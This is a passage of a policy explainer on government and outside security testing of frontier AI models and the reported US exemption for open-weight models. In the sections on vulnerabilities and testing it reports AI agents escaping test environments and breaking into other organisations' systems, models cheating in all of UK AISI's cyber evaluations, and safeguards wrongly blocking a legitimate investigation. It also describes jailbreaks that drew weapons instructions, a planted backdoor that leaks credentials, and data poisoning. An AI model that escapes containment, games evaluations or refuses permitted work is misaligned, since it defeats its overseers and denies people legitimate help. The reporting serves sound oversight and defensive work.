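# Testing frontier AI models before release and after: government review, public scrutiny and the exemption for open-weight models

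## What does it mean to test an AI model before or after release?

Security testing of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is the search for ways they could cause serious harm or help someone cause it. A pre-release review is a government body's examination of a model before outside users get it. Post-release testing is any testing after that, whether by the developer, researchers, paying customers or people with bad intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, do much of the official testing. Since August 2026 the US government has asked makers of the strongest models to submit them for voluntary review. The Straits Times reports in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that the government exempts models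 whose weights anyone can download.

### Weights and the running copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. Ordinary program code uses them to produce answers. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model and alter it by training it further.

A closed model stays on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never get a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers often publish only the weights, so "open-weight" does not mean "open-source". Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes researchers at the security company F5, who point out that the makers of Chinese open-weight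 models mostly keep the training data to themselves.

For testing, the practical difference is who controls the running copy of the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control how their customers deal with the helper, while others let people take it home. A company that runs the model itself can add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. It can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this after it found people using Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons.

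Whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether it has any such controls. In joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies that they may have to supply the controls themselves. They add that open weights alone do not determine how risky a system is, since much depends on the model, its use and the protections around it. A maker can also offer a model as a filtered service while other people run unfiltered copies of it at home.

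### Jailbreaks, software flaws and backdoors

"Vulnerability" has at least three meanings in this field: a weakness in a model's safeguards, a flaw in other software that a model can find, or tampering hidden in the model itself. Mixing up these meanings causes much confusion about the value of early testing.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* focuses on technical safeguards, which developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Typical examples are refusals learned in training, classifiers, and monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for clients, spent a week testing Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Mindgard told CBS News that by the end of the week the model was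 producing bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back.

Developers can look for jailbreaks before release, once the safeguards are complete enough to attack. They have to keep looking after release, because people keep inventing new methods for as long as the model is in use. This testing is probably most productive after release, when many more people are trying, provided that somebody can still strengthen the safeguards on the copies in use.

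Software vulnerabilities are different because the weakness is in the software being tested, not in the AI model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used programs for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system simply by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw to the maintainers, who have since patched it. They had to fix OpenBSD itself, since no change to Mythos Preview would have made it safer. Maintainers benefit most from a search done before the model is generally available, while few others have an equally capable tool.

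A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model's weights. The model works normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. It then does what the attacker trained it to do. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the altered model inside a coding tool, it disclosed a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared.

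Tampering can also begin much earlier, in a model's training data. Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents to the training data. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish when given the trigger, but 100 did not reliably have this effect. The number needed stayed roughly constant as the models grew, although the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. It remains unclear whether this holds for still larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish.

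Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor, since the tester would have to find the trigger by chance. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from traces inside the model. It needs the model files, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model, and it works best where the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft tried it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Good times to check for tampering are during training, when the developer can still inspect the data, and again when a customer receives the file. Someone may have altered and repackaged the model in between, and a review of the original before release would not cover that copy. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise customers to check the file's cryptographic signature before they test how the model behaves. The signature shows whether the file is the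 one the developer published.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. A safeguard test measures whether the safeguards block misuse and how much work it takes to defeat them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a later Moonshot model, is an example of a capability measurement. It tested how far Kimi K3 could get in a long, multi-step attack on a simulated company network. TechInformed reported that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work, and 28.5 for the leading US models. Later steps are harder, so these figures are not proportional to skill. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it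 and gave it initial access to the network.

Safeguard tests can measure how much effort it takes to bypass a model's protections. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. UK AISI also found weaknesses in every system it had tested. The effort figure is more useful, because a safeguard that takes an expert many hours to bypass will stop most people. A thorough test should also count how often safeguards block legitimate requests. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use advanced closed models to investigate. Those models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

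Testers who confuse the two kinds of test can badly misread the result. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester may still not know whether it could write one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the safeguards on a released product can hide how capable the underlying model is. It recommends that developers give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse, and let them switch the classifiers off. Otherwise a company could report reassuring scores that would no longer hold once someone found a jailbreak.

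The capability and safeguard results for a model can also support different conclusions about its risk. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated this Chinese open-weight model level with a US model released in December 2025 on general abilities and with one from February 2026 on cyber abilities, but described its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. A strong safeguard result can offset a worrying capability result for a closed model, but much less so for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

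### The stages of release

Developers usually release a model in stages. Their own staff use it first. Trusted partners, which are organisations given the model before the public chiefly so they can strengthen their defences, may come next. General access then opens the model as a service to anyone with an account. If the developer publishes the weights, it does so at the same time as general access or later.

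Many models skip a stage or stop partway. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for some weeks, then gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to release that model to the public. In October 2026 Anthropic added a programme between partner access and public release. The programme offers qualifying security professionals three tiers of access, covers Anthropic's most capable models and loosens the classifiers for these users.

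"Before release" can therefore mean before any of these steps, and official documents and press reports use it differently. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for government access for up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners". That review would take place before those partners receive the model, though the developer's staff may have been using it for months. In May 2026, CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the agreements as covering access before public release, which would allow a test after partners already had the model.

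A model can also be tested after its release but before its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and UK AISI and CAISI prepared their preliminary assessment between the two. GLM-5.2 had no such interval because its developer released it as an open-weight model on June 16. By the dates in CAISI (2026), the US assessment was complete 22 days later, on July 8.

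The first stage also carries risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped from secure test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. A review that begins when the developer is ready to share a model comes too late to prevent such harm. Contact could in principle start earlier, because the order lets developers ask the government whether a model still "under development" counts as a covered frontier model, the order's term for one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

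### Who tests, and with what access

What testers can find depends heavily on their access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each word it produced, and may let the tester train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as training data, source code and company records, and notes that outsiders often get no more than black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

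Outside evaluators also have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Tester | Usual stage | Access to a closed model | Access to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | From training onwards | Everything, including records of use | Everything except a view of downloaded copies |
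| Government body | Any stage the developer agrees to; after general access, no agreement needed | Often requests and answers only; sometimes a version without refusals or classifiers | The full weights once they are public |
| Contractor hired to evaluate | Shortly before general access | Whatever the contract allows, commonly for days rather than weeks | The full weights, earlier if the developer shares them |
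| Bounty hunter, paid for each weakness reported | Mostly after general access | The service, within the rules of the bounty programme | The full weights |
| Customer | After general access, or as a trusted partner | The service, through an account | The full weights, with controls of the customer's own |
| Attacker | After general access, or earlier through theft | The service, until the developer notices and closes the account | The full weights, unobserved and without a time limit |

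Publishing a model's weights gives every outsider the white-box access that evaluators of closed models have to negotiate for, which is a real advantage for testing. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open-weight systems with allowing widespread red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A July 2026 industry letter published by Microsoft says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. But the weights do not come with the training data or the developer's internal test results, and attackers get the weights at the same time as everyone else.

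The choice between testing an AI model before release and testing it afterward depends on who learns of a weakness first and what they can still do about it. An attacker who finds a weakness first does not have to tell anyone. If the developer of a closed model learns of one, it can tighten a classifier or withdraw the model. The maintainer of a flawed program can write a patch, but the patch protects only those who install it. The publisher of an open-weight model can issue a better version but, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in 2024, cannot take back the copies that people have already downloaded.

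## What does the US review programme ask for, and what does it exempt?

The US government examines AI models early in two ways, both voluntary for developers. CAISI has tested models since 2024 under agreements with individual companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added a framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The order does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. According to press reports, the framework exempts open-weight models, but the White House has kept the framework private.

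### From the 2024 agreements to the June order

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, but its main work stayed much the same. Tom's Hardware describes that work as evaluating models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

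CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total probably includes tests of released models too, because the agreements cover both and NIST does not count them separately. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

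By then the White House was considering stronger measures, and officials were meeting technology companies to discuss security concerns about models such as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a plan to require the Pentagon to test the safety of models before federal, state and local governments used them. Tom's Hardware mentions reports from the same day of a possible mandatory review before release. The order includes neither proposal. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The version that Trump signed, after a postponement, allows up to 30 days.

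### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order sets the rules for reviewing models. It gave three officials 60 days to set up the programme: the Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, is only one of the people they had to consult.

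These officials had to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The government can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

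The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets secret criteria. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. The order partly addresses the first problem by letting developers ask about a model during development.

The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was poor at hacking, would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test that model under its own older agreements, which is one reason they still matter.

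The officials had to design a voluntary framework for models that qualify. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidential information and intellectual property and guard against misuse by insiders. They can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. The stated purpose of this early access is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The same order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

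Joint selection gives the government a say in a commercial decision. Anthropic had already shared Mythos Preview with partners before the order. Under the framework, officials would help decide which partners get access next, and Ropes & Gray warns that selected companies could gain an advantage over competitors that have to wait.

Section 3 contains no procedure for handling a bad result. It does not require the developer to fix a problem or delay the release, or the government to publish its findings. It also rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order repeats this limit and contrasts the programme with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

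That limit applies only to section 3. Congress could still pass a law requiring testing, and the government has other powers over AI companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) recounts how the government used export controls in June 2026 to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for a time. After that, a developer might reasonably hesitate to decline a voluntary review. Industry executives told The Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. Ropes & Gray expects broad participation to make the voluntary scheme close to a requirement.

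### Thirty days before what?

In the order as the White House published it, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as a trusted partner too. Much of the press described the 30 days as a period before public release. Forlini used the phrase "prior to their public release", and Gizmodo wrote of a "wider release".

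The two readings can lead to very different start dates. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on March 1, 2027 and to the public on May 1. Under the order, a full 30-day review would start on January 30. If the period ran up to public release instead, the review would start on April 1, after partners had been using the model for a month. An early review lets officials raise concerns before partners get access. But the developer may still be changing the model and its safeguards, so the version officials test could differ from the one the public gets.

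The order also sets thirty days as a maximum with no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. It gives no starting date for a developer that skips the partner stage and releases a model straight to the public, although the unpublished framework may deal with this.

The order neither exempts nor mentions open-weight models. Whether a model qualifies depends on its cyber capabilities, so an open-weight model above the threshold would be a covered frontier model under the order's text. Section 3 creates no licensing power over activities including "publication" and "distribution", and both words would cover putting weights online. That protects every developer from compulsion under the section, but it does not exclude open-weight models from the voluntary review. If there is an exemption, officials must have added it when they designed the framework or decided how to apply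 it.

### The August framework and its reported exemption

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later, a White House official said the framework had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, administration staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini was less sure the work was over, because people at the meeting discussed holding another event on the proposal.

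News of the exemption came out of that meeting. Ramkumar (2026) reported it for The Wall Street Journal the same day in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The Business Times published Reuters' account as *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report, which focused on Chinese models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) followed for POLITICO on August 5 with *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

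| Report | Unnamed sources for the exemption | Reported treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal | "People familiar with the matter" | US open models are exempt; only closed US models at the state of the art in cybersecurity and hacking need be submitted |
| The Business Times, from Reuters | Two | The government will not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests |
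| The Straits Times, from Bloomberg | "People familiar with the matter" | Chinese open-weight models will not be subject to testing |
| Dahlkamp and colleagues, POLITICO | Three | The policy does not apply to open-source or open-weight models |

These accounts are consistent, because if the government asks only for closed US models, it leaves out open-weight models from every country. It would also leave out closed models from foreign developers, although the reports do not discuss them. The agreement between the four reports makes the exemption likely, but it is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations, since few people knew what was in the framework and the reporters may have spoken to some of the same ones. None of the reports quotes a named official confirming the exemption. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross praised US open-source AI and called for a "flexible" framework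 at a conference in Las Vegas that week, but his remarks as reported in The Straits Times do not mention an exemption.

"Exempt" could also mean two things in a voluntary programme. The government may not ask for open-weight models but still accept one if its developer offers it, or it may decline to test them under the framework at all. Reuters' wording points to a refusal, while the Journal's fits either reading. The difference would matter to a US company that wanted an official check before publishing its weights, but probably less to a Chinese company. Ropes & Gray notes that foreign developers could face objections at home if they handed a model to a US intelligence agency, so few Chinese developers would be likely to volunteer anyway.

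It is also unclear which closed models the government wants to review. Ramkumar's sources said companies and officials could disagree about what counts as the state of the art. The sources expected the framework to cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part.

This description differs from the one in the order. The order calls for a threshold, which could be a fixed level of ability that more models reach over time. "State of the art" is normally a comparison with the best models available. A model that stays a few months behind the leaders might never count as state of the art, even after it became much better at hacking than the models that worried officials in 2026. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are using a fixed level, a comparison or a mixture of the two.

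The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a second-hand Chinese-language summary of the US reports, includes a claim that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best US systems, which is consistent with the gap UK AISI and CAISI measured between Kimi K3 and the leading US models. Officials have not publicly given a reason for the exemption, but if that gap is the reason, they would have grounds to reconsider as it closes.

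The reports concern tests under the new framework, and CAISI's own agreements may work differently. NIST announced them as agreements with companies and did not limit them to closed models. OpenAI, for example, has released both open-weight and closed models, so CAISI could perhaps examine its next open-weight model before release if the company agreed. Under the exemption, the government does not request early access to an open-weight model, but it may still test the model once the weights are public.

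### What the White House has not published

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold. It does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people who said that only participating companies would get the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than a month later, on September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not released the text. There was no sign of a release by early December.

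The government has good reasons to keep parts of the programme secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But these reasons hardly apply to basic rules, such as which kinds of developer the government asks to take part or when a review begins.

Without the text, several practical matters remain open:

- It is not clear which agency carries out the tests, or whether developers have to hand over a version without safeguards.
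- Nobody outside the process knows who the trusted partners are. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not reply.
- The reports do not explain how the exemption treats a model that changes status. If a US developer offered a model as a service before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the government might treat the model as closed at first, or as exempt from the start.
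- The consequences of an alarming result are unknown. A developer might have to agree to changes as a condition of taking part, or might be free to ignore the findings.

If a promise to publish the weights is enough to avoid review, a company could make that promise before deciding whether to publish them. A careful rule would define when the exemption begins and what happens if the company changes its mind. The framework may contain such a rule, but the press reports do not mention one.

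### The government's testers

In May 2026 NIST called CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. Less than a month later, the order put the NSA director in charge of deciding which models needed special attention. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. How the two arrangements fit together is still unclear. A developer with a CAISI agreement might go through two reviews of the same model, or CAISI might do the testing that the NSA director relies on to decide.

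CAISI has few resources for such an important role. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Yet most of the leading developers it is supposed to check are American. The NSA has its own staff and money, but the order has its director cover only cyber capabilities, so CAISI's small budget matters most for biological and chemical risks.

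The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. By November it still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling the role.

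Meanwhile, the public can no longer see much of CAISI's work. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to the Journal. They expected it to continue testing and to share the results within the government. The pause does not seem to have covered everything, because CAISI's July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are public. Both are Chinese open-weight models, so officials may have been mainly concerned about reports on US companies. In August, members of Congress asked why publication had stopped. It had not resumed when the Associated Press reported on the centre on November 8.

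Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The risk to the centre's independence is greater while it publishes nothing, because outsiders have no original report to compare with what officials say in public.

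On August 4, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the US securities industry runs to supervise brokers. Companies would have a large say over safety reviews under his proposal. It was unclear in August whether the proposal was connected to the June order.

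### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined a voluntary White House accord. They agreed to hire independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done earlier that year.

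On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By January 31, 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

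These audits could catch problems that a 30-day review would miss, because an auditor can examine models while a company is still developing and using them internally. But the reported commitments do not make a release depend on the auditor's findings, and each company pays for its own auditor. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

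The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, whose Llama and Nemotron models Reuters cites as examples of open models. An auditor might therefore examine an open-weight model before its developer publishes it, even if the government does not. The agreed dates do not establish whether the auditors' work must cover such models.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its announced tasks include dealing with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure but not testing models, though it could still influence what happens to test results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and a senior Pentagon official suggested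 the government would treat model safety as a national security matter, with more secrecy. The Associated Press does not name the White House office to which CAISSI's staff now report, so it is unclear whether their findings go to the Force.

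## What can government testers find before a model is released?

Government testers can show before release that a model has dangerous capabilities. They can also find flaws in its safeguards in time for the developer to fix them, though they cannot show that no flaws remain. How much they find depends heavily on which version of the model they get and how long they have to test it. Most of the public evidence comes from UK AISI, because the US benchmark is classified and CAISI has published little about American models.

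### From first access to retest

The developer starts by giving the testers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. Both sides have to agree which safeguards will be on. They need to be off for a capability test. UK AISI says it "deliberately disables" developers' cyber classifiers, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The developer may also set conditions for keeping the model contained, because agents have acted against real people and organisations during tests. In August 2026 OpenAI promised outside testers a list of recommended security controls for its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

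Trained refusals can distort a result as much as classifiers can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that the company published with the model on September 3, includes a 60-question test of practical biological knowledge. OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a warning. Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 90% when it counted them as right. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, could test this more directly because OpenAI gave it a helpful-only version of Astra as well as two versions with safeguards.

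The testers also need to know whether they can read the model's reasoning. Advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can help a tester tell a deliberate breach of the rules from a mistake. UK AISI read Astra's raw reasoning in some tests but relied on summaries in others, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

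Next the testers choose tasks and decide how much computing power the model may use on each. The tasks might range from short ones, such as finding one flaw in one program, to long ones, such as taking over a whole network. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable a model appeared and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. If the limit is low, a model can look harmless even though a patient attacker could do damage with it.

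Testers can score a task most easily when it has a definite end, such as retrieving a protected file. A computer can check automatically whether the model succeeded, but that check may not show how. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts, or have another model read them, before trusting the score.

The testers then report to the developer, which decides whether to retrain the model to refuse more requests, tighten a classifier, add monitoring or release the model as it is. A retest should repeat the attacks that worked and add new ones, since a developer can block one prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI did both with Astra, though with its own automated attackers. It tried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new attacks.

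### What joint testing fixed in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic described this cycle publicly in September 2025, and UK AISI published its own account of working with both companies. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

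That is very fast, but CAISI found the flaws in the released product. Its early access had helped it learn how the system worked. The case is therefore better evidence for continuous testing by a well-informed government team than for a review that ends on launch day.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers. Their testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response. Restructuring takes longer than patching, so testers need to find such a problem well before launch for the developer to fix it in time.

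Safeguards did get harder to break over this period. The fortyfold improvement mentioned earlier is the increase in the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Joint testing may have contributed, but the figure does not separate its effect from that of the developers' own work.

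### What a government adds

Developers already do a lot of testing themselves. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used web browser without human guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

Government testers can use knowledge that the government would not share with a company, such as which systems a hostile state is trying to enter and how. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design of UK AISI's hardest simulated network.

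But keeping a benchmark secret, as the US does, makes errors harder to catch. UK AISI made a serious error in setting up its hardest test, and outsiders know how to interpret the result because the institute disclosed the error. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could go uncorrected for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers.

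Governments can also put competing companies' models through the same test. A developer usually cannot get a rival's unreleased model, let alone one with its safeguards off. UK AISI has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The top two are too close to rank with much confidence, but the gap to the others is large. Officials could not have learned this from each company's own scores if those came from different tests.

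The remaining advantage is independence, because UK AISI earns nothing from a launch. It relies on developers for early access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but it has still published results that they would probably have preferred to avoid.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can let a model attack freely. UK AISI has experts build its ranges as chains of steps, and a model must complete each step to reach the next. The Last Ones, a 32-step range, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy, a later range, has stronger defences and no planted way in.

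| Range | Model | Attempts in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, or 3 of 10 in another account |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

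Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Tech Jacks Solutions, which had the figures second-hand, reports that successes rose from three in ten attempts to six in ten with a newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint may well have been better, but luck could also explain the difference. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The first success is more informative than the change in the rate, because it proved that a model could complete the whole attack without help.

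The Zero Energy results are much clearer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a company network with separate sections for offices, administrators and research. The models started on an outside machine without login details and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research section. UK AISI told them the goal but not how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

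UK AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, but Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. Testers could therefore use the range to distinguish strong models for only a very short time, and a fixed pass mark based on it would have gone out of date just as quickly.

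The setup error, a wrongly configured router, let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. UK AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network, but weaker evidence that they can get in.

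The range also had no security staff watching for intruders, and UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. UK AISI considers its results a minimum, because more computing power, better tools or a human guide could improve them.

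### Attacks that nobody asked for

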